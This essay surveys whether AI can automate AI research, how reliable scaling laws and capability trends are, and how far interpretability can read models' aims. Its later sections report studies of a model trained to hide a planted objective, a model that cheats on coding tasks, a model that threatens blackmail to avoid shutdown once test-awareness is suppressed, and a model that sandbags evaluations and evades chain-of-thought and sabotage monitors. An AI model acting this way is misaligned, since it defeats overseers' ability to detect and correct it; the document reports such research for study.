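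Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested work that has no automatic score. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

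The agents did all the engineering, which surprised most of the researchers Kirgis and colleagues had asked for predictions. But the agents failed at judgement. They had sensible ideas but dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours after weak tests, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the papers, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing course. A run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

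Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the progress at AI companies depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a fixed score. The difference matters a great deal if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest past gain came from a new design. An agent that can only improve a fixed score might still find many more changes like SwiGLU.

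Developers may also become able to train agents on open-ended research, which currently lacks a score to train against. A reliable AI reviewer could supply one. The agents' own reviewing tool never accepted a draft and found many of the faults that the human graders found. But nobody knows yet whether it was reliable, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well on two bad papers.

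### Whether the loop feeds itself

If AI improves AI research, the improved AI could improve it further. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when that loop would accelerate without any extra people or chips. Their basic condition is:

(effect of past discoveries on new ones) + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new discoveries) > 1

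Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. If 1% more efficient training raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.8%, the loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. If past discoveries contribute another 0.3 directly, the total is 0.7, and growth slows unless people add researchers or computing power. If the total were above 1, growth would speed up by itself.

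Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added roughly 9% since coding agents arrived. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" but appears to be strengthening. Both numbers are uncertain because the 9% comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and because companies publish little of the data needed for the model.

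A loop that passed the threshold might later fall back below it. For example, if two stages of training cost the same and AI can make only one cheaper, the total cost can at most halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary "growth spurts". They also warn that AI could become much better at making training efficient without improving as much at other work.

Computing power also limits the speed. Cannell calculated in 2023 that a human-level AI that somehow seized all the world's best AI chips would still need about ten days to train its successor under his less favourable assumptions. Such limits can quickly become outdated. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. Three years of such growth would cut ten days to about seven hours, though seizing every chip would still be extremely difficult.

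Defenders of the argument from opacity can fairly say that this kind of search doesn't require understanding, and that AI is doing more and more of it. Step 4 doesn't require a self-sustaining loop, because companies can keep buying chips. Critics can fairly reply that nobody has shown this process going far beyond the best humans on tasks that have no clear score, and that AI agents did badly when researchers tested them on such tasks.

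Critics should take step 4 more seriously if agents start to win acceptances in tests like the one by Kirgis and colleagues, if the 9% return rises past 15%, or if an AI discovers a design whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did. Defenders should lower their estimates if the share of research that AI leads keeps rising while training methods improve no faster than before. AI companies could help settle this by publishing how quickly their training is becoming more efficient and what share of their technical advances AI produced. Cunningham and colleagues ask for both figures, and for how much companies spend on running AI models for research. They found no public data on that spending.

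## Do measured trends foretell what the next systems will do?

Trial and error would be less alarming if developers could predict the results. They can predict one quantity, a model's loss, which measures its prediction error. A large training run costs too much to repeat, so engineers first train many small models, fit a curve to their losses and use it to predict the large model's loss. Nobody has a complete explanation of why these curves, known as scaling laws, hold, but companies have planned very expensive models around them.

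### A formula for average error

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. They fitted this formula to the losses:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Even a perfect model would have a loss of E, because the same words can continue in many different ways. The other two terms are the loss added by having a limited number of weights and a limited number of training tokens.

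For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times as many of each, it gives 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. The larger run needs about 100 times as much computation, because computation is roughly proportional to weights times tokens. It roughly halves the avoidable part of the error and raises the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) from about 14% to 16%, compared with 18% for a perfect model.

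Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their results on a much larger model. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and had learned from 300 billion tokens. They calculated that the computation used to train Gopher would achieve more with a model about a quarter of the size and over four times the text. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on nearly every test. Training Chinchilla took nearly 200 times as many operations as the largest runs in one of their three methods, which had used 3 × 10²¹. So engineers can predict something about a system far beyond the range they have measured, even though they can't interpret its inner workings.

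A smooth curve can also mislead people for years. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law and used it to recommend making a model 5.5 times larger, but its training text only 1.8 times larger, for every tenfold increase in computation. Companies followed this advice and built models that were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the mistake partly on Kaplan and colleagues' use of the same training schedule in every run.

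Even the methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used disagree more when extended to much larger models. For a model with 400 million weights, two of them give similar recommendations of 7.7 billion and 9.2 billion tokens, but for 10 trillion weights they give 292 trillion and 1,425 trillion.

*Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (2025) notes that other researchers have disputed the exact values of the formula's constants. The constants also depend on the training text. With those that *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted to a different collection of web pages, the two losses worked out above become 2.02 and 1.94. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs outside the range of the fit and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in computation between those runs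 and the fitted ones grew.

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave out most of what people want to know, because no term in the formula represents arithmetic, chemistry or deceit. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla scored almost 18 percentage points higher than Gopher in conceptual physics, but lower in college mathematics, with 32% against Gopher's 37%. The difference in mathematics may be chance, since it amounts to about five questions, but nobody could have used the formula to predict either result.

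### When steady improvement looks like a jump

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models did no better than guessing but larger ones suddenly did well. They called these emergent abilities and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models. If dangerous skills appeared this way, a company might get no warning before training a model that had one. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

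Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number, it gets each digit right with the same probability, and its errors are independent. If it gets credit only when every digit is correct, its expected score is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
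| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. An examiner who set 100 problems at the 60% stage would more likely than not see no correct answers and might conclude that the model couldn't do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues traced many of the jumps to how the tests were scored, but such a jump can still matter. A bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten still goes to the wrong account, and a program written to break into a computer either works or doesn't. The explanation helps with forecasting only when testers know which partial successes to measure, and they can't know that for a skill nobody has thought of.

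*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of what researchers can learn from small models, concludes that well-chosen scores remove some, but not all, of the irregularity in how performance changes with scale. It cites Lourie and colleagues' finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), they report tasks on which performance jumped, showed no trend, or rose and fell. Changing the training text, or the text used to measure the loss, could also change the trend. They reused models from two earlier projects, which may share a bias, and they acknowledge that better methods may overcome these difficulties. Still, an engineer who has seen performance improve smoothly on one task can't assume that it will on the next.

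More encouragingly, loss tracks ability if developers hold the training text fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* credits this finding to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that it held across different model sizes and designs and different ways of splitting text into tokens. The overview expresses loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.94 is a perplexity of about 7, as though the model were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

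OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. That could help outsiders, but developers usually change their training text between models, so the condition that Mayilvahanan and colleagues relied on may not hold. Base-model perplexity is also measured before reinforcement learning, which can add abilities that perplexity does not predict.

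### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability more directly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for a task that the model is expected to have a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model itself takes. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, records how long people take, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The tasks are mostly in software.

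The horizon has grown exponentially, but estimates of its doubling time vary with the period measured. METR's older estimate was seven months. Globaia, an organisation that publishes charts of AI progress, gives 129 days for the trend since 2023. After revising its tasks in January, METR (2026) estimated 89 days for the period since 2024. Growth from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, requires seven doublings. These would take 1.7 years at METR's newer rate, 2.5 years at Globaia's and just over four years at METR's older rate.

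The revision was also a check on the method. When METR re-estimated 14 models with the new tasks, the results mostly fell within the old margins of error. But those margins are wide. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

The trend also depends on the success rate required. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 5.9 hours, and Opus 4.6 doubled it. At an 80% success rate, however, the horizon rose only from 66 minutes to 70. Two models can't establish a pattern when the margins of error are this wide, but someone deciding what work an AI could do unchecked would have seen hardly any progress.

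By April 2026, the best model had reached a time horizon of roughly 17 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes almost all of them, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond the data. Metavert found in October that METR had last logged an update on 8 May. METR's horizons therefore can't show whether the exponential trend continued through the rest of 2026.

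### An index and a set of puzzles

Epoch AI, a research institute, deals with the problem of worn-out tests by combining more than fifty of them into its Capabilities Index. It estimates each test's difficulty from the results of models that took several of the tests, then gives each model a single score. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. On Globaia's chart, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

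Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. These models learn to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without that training improved by 6 points a year. A line rising 14 points a year from the 136.6 that Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1-mini reaches about 167 in November 2026, so the newest score is about half a year ahead of it. Part of that gap may come from Epoch AI refitting the whole index as it adds models, which can shift earlier scores by a few points.

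Epoch AI estimates that progress had already sped up once, by 90% in April 2024. Forecasts that extended the earlier trend would have been too low. Epoch AI connects the speedup with reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. That explanation is plausible, but the timing doesn't match closely, because the estimated date is five months before the first reasoning models came out.

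The rate of improvement may have changed again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on the company's own version of the index. Their scores rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the rate increased 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes most of this increase to AI's help with research.

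How sharp the bend looks depends on which models one plots. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes of METR's findings that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single step up at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR adds other companies' models. METR thinks 1.4 is closer to the truth if Anthropic was simply catching up in 2025, but too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models to these tests. Outsiders can't judge between these explanations because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

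A score can also rise much faster than any of these trends. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a system must explore, work out how the game behaves, choose a goal and plan how to reach it. When the ARC Prize organisation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores were measured with the Standard harness, a program that passes information between the game and the model. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep.

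Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long exchanges. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this was a different test from the one on the Standard harness, where OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, although many people compared the two figures. The better harness mattered more than extra reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness when reasoning effort was set to none, well above its best result on the Standard harness.

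GPT-5.6 Sol had shown the same effect in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, while Sol finished all six with OpenAI's own harness. OpenAI wanted its model to look good, but the gain shows that a low score can reflect a poor set-up. Anyone who took the leaderboard as the limit of what Sol could do would have badly underestimated it, even though the model itself had not changed.

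### Forecasters who were too slow, and too fast

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt asked 73 competitive forecasters to predict the best MMLU score. On average they expected 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022, passing the June 2023 forecast about fifteen months early.

A newer forecast was further off. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task the model can do without writing out intermediate steps. Its researchers had extrapolated from data for 2019 to April 2026 and expected such horizons to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their estimate for Astra, released in September 2026, was in line with the 30 minutes that the UK's AI Security Institute had measured on mathematics alone. They say the estimate is rough because their collection has too few long tasks, but the 30-minute horizon they expected around 2030 seems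 to have arrived within months.

*AI 2027*, the forecast written as a story, has missed in both directions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that when the forecast came out in April 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a median of 2028 for the story's runaway acceleration, though he still considered 2027 the single most likely year. Those estimates are compatible if much of the probability lies in later years, and an arrival in 2029 would not have refuted him.

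By December 2025, the group that wrote the story, AI Futures Project, had moved its forecast for the full automation of coding about three to five years later than in its previous model (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). This was in large part because the group expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also said that extrapolating METR's horizons, the method they had relied on, has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon would mean AI can replace programmers, or whether any finite one would.

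METR's assessment of Anthropic then reversed most of the correction. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of the gain, AI alone is speeding up progress about 1.7 times (2^0.8). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in November that this is five months ahead of the story. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given a pace this fast less than a 4% chance. Unless people deliberately slow down, they now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than employ the best human team with no AI.

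These forecasters are well informed, publish their models and admit their mistakes, yet in eleven months their forecast moved years later and then most of the way back. The last move rests largely on one organisation's judgement of one company. Others were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own staff hadn't expected much acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The misses are a good reason for wide ranges, but most of these forecasters expected too little, so their errors don't support the assumption that forecasters always exaggerate.

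### From scores to aims and superintelligence

Cowen's "radical agnosticism" goes too far if it means that nobody can foresee anything about AI. Loss has followed a simple formula over a wide range, and the index rose in a nearly straight line for about two years, though no theory explains either. Deutsch's objection is stronger, because we can use a trend to estimate roughly how much progress to expect without knowing which discovery will bring it, and a new method such as reasoning can change the slope.

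The measured trends also don't show what a system will aim at. Hoffmann and colleagues tested something close to this when they compared Chinchilla with Gopher, which predicts text less well. A program that rates toxic language from 0 to 1 gave 25,000 passages written by Chinchilla an average score of 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher. On a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, however, Chinchilla gave 43.6% truthful answers and Gopher 29.5%. The same improvement in prediction came with a large change in one kind of conduct and almost none in another. Toxicity and truthfulness are at least visible in the text, but a system's aims may not be, and nobody has measured how they change as prediction improves.

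The trends don't establish that future systems will be superintelligent either. METR rates tasks by how long they take human experts, so its method can't be applied to a task that no human could do. A system with a horizon of 2,000 hours would have a 50% chance of completing a software project that takes an expert a year. That would be remarkable, but teams of people already complete such projects, so the system could still fall well short of superintelligence.

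Forecasters who extrapolate from the measured range to superintelligence also assume that AI will keep speeding up its own development. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. If the speed-up was a single jump, progress in 2027 would equal roughly two years of progress at the old rate. The model that Lifland and colleagues use gives four to five years' worth if each gain speeds up the next.

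The data so far fit both possibilities. Writers at the publication Scheme, whose analysis Globaia summarises, suggest that the jump may have come from one bigger training run. If the real speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times, they expect superintelligence around 2030. Against their suggestion, METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, though much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and warns that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift the dates dramatically.

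Further scores could help to distinguish a single jump from a self-feeding loop. After a single jump, Anthropic's models should keep gaining about 29 points a year on the company's index, whereas a loop should make the yearly gain grow. But the difference would appear first in the company's unreleased models, which outsiders learn about only when Anthropic lets someone examine them.

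## How much of the inside can now be read?

Scores and trends don't measure a system's aims, so anyone who wants to know those aims before the system acts on them has to look inside it. Researchers can now identify some of the concepts a model uses, trace some of the steps that lead to an answer, and change the answer by altering a step. Most of what happens in a large network is still unexplained, and one leading team has stopped trying to explain all of it.

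### Why single neurons mislead

Between the two matrix multiplications in a layer's feed-forward part is a row of numbers that engineers call neurons. To find out what a neuron does, a researcher might collect the passages that make it most active and look for a common theme, but often there isn't one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, explain that a neuron typically does several jobs that seem to have nothing to do with each other. Part of the reason, researchers think, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. A made-up network with two neurons could store three concepts like this:

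| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Paris | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tax law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If neuron 1 is at −0.5, the text could be about Paris or tax law. Reading both neurons together shows which, because each concept has its own direction. This works only while few concepts are active at once. If a text involved all three concepts, their vectors would add up to (0, 0) and the network would lose the information about all of them.

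A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes a vector h from the model and computes:

f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one "feature", each d is that feature's direction, and ĥ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild h from the features. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to reduce this quantity:

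‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises a poor copy of h, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In the example, suppose the rows of W are the three directions and b is zero. For a text about Paris, the dot products are about −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into (0, 1, 0), so only the Paris feature is active.

Researchers train the autoencoder without specifying which concepts it should learn. They name the features afterwards by reading the texts that activate them, so every label is an interpretation.

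### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's researchers use attribution graphs to try to show how one active concept leads to another, which a list of active concepts doesn't show. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to stand in for the model's feed-forward parts, with 30 million features in place of the neurons. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, then removed the minor contributions to produce a diagram of steps.

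The stand-in copies the model imperfectly, so the diagram includes "error nodes" for whatever the stand-in missed, and nobody can interpret those. The diagram also takes the attention shares as given, so it can't show why the model drew on one word and not another.

In the introductory example, Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

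The graph describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by interfering with Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave words that weren't capitals. Then they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the Texas step to reach its answer, because a researcher who had mislabelled those features would have had no reason to expect "Sacramento".

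The same methods help explain how a model adds 36 and 59. In one model, Anthropic's researchers found separate circuits for the last digit and for the rough size of the total. Lindsey and colleagues also cite studies of language models that reached other conclusions. One found that a model used a collection of rules of thumb, and another found that a model placed numbers along a helix and added them a bit like moving the hands of a clock. These findings could all be correct, but if so, an explanation of one network may not apply to another, even for addition.

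Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are all successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A trained reader usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture for one prompt. At that rate, ten people working full time would cover about 13,000 prompts a year, far fewer than a popular chatbot answers in an hour.

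### A planted objective

For safety, researchers need to find a model's aims, not just facts it has stored, such as state capitals. To provide a practice target, Marks and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to believe that reward models, the automatic graders used in training, have fixed biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They also trained it to satisfy these biases and hide that it was doing so. Teams then tested auditing methods on the model. Some could examine its internals, while others could only question it.

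Lindsey and colleagues examined the same model and found a feature that represents the idea of these biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, whatever the subject, but in only one of the 100 when they presented the same questions as plain text. Training had apparently tied the objective to the assistant character. The model also had a habit of following a poem with an unrequested rhyme about having written it. Suppressing the bias-related features cut the probability of that rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

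The chocolate was harder to explain. When someone asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", mostly because features for ordinary cooking, which were not suspicious in themselves, promoted the word directly without involving the bias features. Suppressing the bias features was still enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

Unlike the auditor of a new model, the researchers also knew what had been planted. Lindsey and colleagues warn against exaggerating how ready their methods are. They say an audit that found nothing would be only modest evidence that a model was safe, because there is a significant chance the auditors would have missed a problem.

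### Google DeepMind changes course

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model really uses, they should help people do something practical. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on the job of detecting harmful requests, including requests that a jailbreak had disguised. They compared autoencoders with a much simpler tool, the linear probe, which computes a score from a vector h in the model:

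score = w · h + b

People label examples as harmful or harmless, and training picks the values of w and b that best separate them. The researchers trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other collections, which included unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

The linear probe was almost perfect. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar examples, and training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's copy of the vector instead of the original, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. The autoencoders did help the team notice accidental formatting differences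 between the harmful and harmless examples.

Other tests have also been discouraging. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods did about as well as autoencoders on several tasks where autoencoders had looked promising. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them found only 7–9% of those features, although their copies of the data accounted for around 71% of its variation. An autoencoder can evidently copy a network's activity well even if it identifies the network's concepts poorly. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, caution that differences in the design and purpose of studies make it hard to draw conclusions about how well the method works.

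Smith and colleagues made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, and they were also pessimistic about transcoders, which Anthropic's graphs depend on. Lindsey and colleagues don't expect transcoders to be the best tool in the long run either. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the Google DeepMind team then changed its whole strategy, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which researchers can measure progress. Nanda, who leads the team, gave a talk on the change (*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, 2025). He cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises tests, in which a simple way of altering the model's activity had worked better than complex ones. He had said earlier, in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, that the hope of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out".

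The success of the linear probe suggests that an alarm can work with little compute. But a linear probe can find only the kinds of behavior that people can label. People can easily write thousands of harmful requests, whereas nobody has a collection of confirmed cases in which a very capable model was secretly working against its makers. Researchers would have to train a probe for that behavior on staged cases and hope that it also worked on real ones.

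### Words the model doesn't write

A newer method from Anthropic needs no labelled examples. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal activity that makes a model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they calculated:

J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(ℓ)

The fraction stands for a table of how fast each number in the final vector changes as each number in the layer's vector increases. The researchers averaged this table over 1,000 prompts and over positions in the text to capture the model's general tendencies. To read a vector, they multiply it by J and then by the matrix that normally turns the final vector into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words. They call the method the Jacobian lens and the patterns it picks out the J-space.

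Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives several examples. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8. The word "spider" appears in the lens, though it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. In another test, they replaced the "France" pattern with the one for "China" in questions about a capital, a language, a continent and a currency, and all four answers changed to match.

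Anthropic reports that the J-space holds at most a few dozen concepts at once and makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers deleted the contents of the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and found facts in passages about as well as before, but its score on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. This is encouraging for people who hope to catch a scheming model, because scheming would take several steps of reasoning.

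Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" In a comparison model without the planted objective, neither word appeared on any prompt. They got a similar result with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When they asked it for an ordinary program to check credit-card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". On prompts unrelated to programming, however, the lens showed no sign of the problem, so an auditor who tried only those would have missed it.

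The lens has also revealed that a model may behave well partly because it recognises a test, which its answers alone could not show. Anthropic's researchers put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written a word. When the researchers switched off the patterns connected with being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

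Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. It works only for single-token concepts, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. More fundamentally, it detects only what a model is disposed to put into words. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, Claude named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Well-practised skills can operate outside the J-space, and a harmful habit, like recommending chocolate, might too.

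Training can also change what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It then behaved better even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Deleting those patterns undid most of the improvement, so they were helping to cause it. But a company that kept training a model until its J-space looked clean would have to check that the behaviour had changed too. Anthropic did this work on its own models, but it has released code for the main methods and a demonstration on models with published weights, so others can test it.

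### Written reasoning is getting harder to monitor

Reasoning models work through problems in text called the chain of thought, which is much easier to read than their vectors. Developers use other AI systems to scan it for signs of misbehaviour. The text is not always a true account of what happened inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Haiku started from an answer it was aiming for and made up an intermediate step to fit. Even so, reading the chain of thought has been one of the main ways to catch a model misbehaving.

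OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that monitoring the model's chain of thought has become less reliable. Astra has more control over what it writes there than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical report as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

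OpenAI points out that these failures came mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to hide. It found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text. It also says that Astra is better behaved than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. Astra may well be better behaved, but the drop in flags is harder to interpret because the model has also become harder to monitor.

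Part of the reason may be that Astra needs to write less, as its 30-minute horizon without written steps suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used recurrent depth, or looped transformers, for part of the network. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more work before producing a token. This saves computing power, but some of the reasoning never becomes text. *Astra is hard to monitor* says some people have read too much into the new design, although its author is alarmed by the result. It quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Outsiders can't tell how much of the decline comes from the design and how much from Astra's greater ability.

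The Jacobian lens could become more useful as written reasoning becomes less useful, because it is meant to show what a model doesn't write. But Gurnee and colleagues developed it on Claude models, and it may need changes to work on a network that loops.

### A theory of averages

Simon and colleagues want another kind of understanding, a physics of training to go with what they see as interpretability's biology. They think such a theory is emerging from five lines of work:

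- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as networks whose layers only multiply by matrices.
- The mathematics also becomes easier in certain limits, for example when a network is infinitely wide.
- Simple formulas, including the scaling laws, describe overall quantities such as average error.
- Researchers can increasingly separate the effects of settings such as the learning rate from everything else, which lets engineers carry good settings from a small network to a large one.
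- Networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations, which suggests that there is something general to explain.

A theory like this would mostly describe averages. Simon and colleagues write that the work describes "coarse aggregate statistics" and aims for accurate average-case predictions rather than worst-case guarantees. Physicists can similarly predict the pressure of a gas without following any single molecule. For safety, the worst case matters more, because a system that sabotaged one task in a million and did the rest perfectly would have an excellent average. Simon and colleagues say their theory shouldn't try to describe everything, and nothing in their programme would reveal the aims of a particular trained model. They hope it will help safety indirectly, by giving interpretability firmer foundations and regulators clearer terms for what they regulate.

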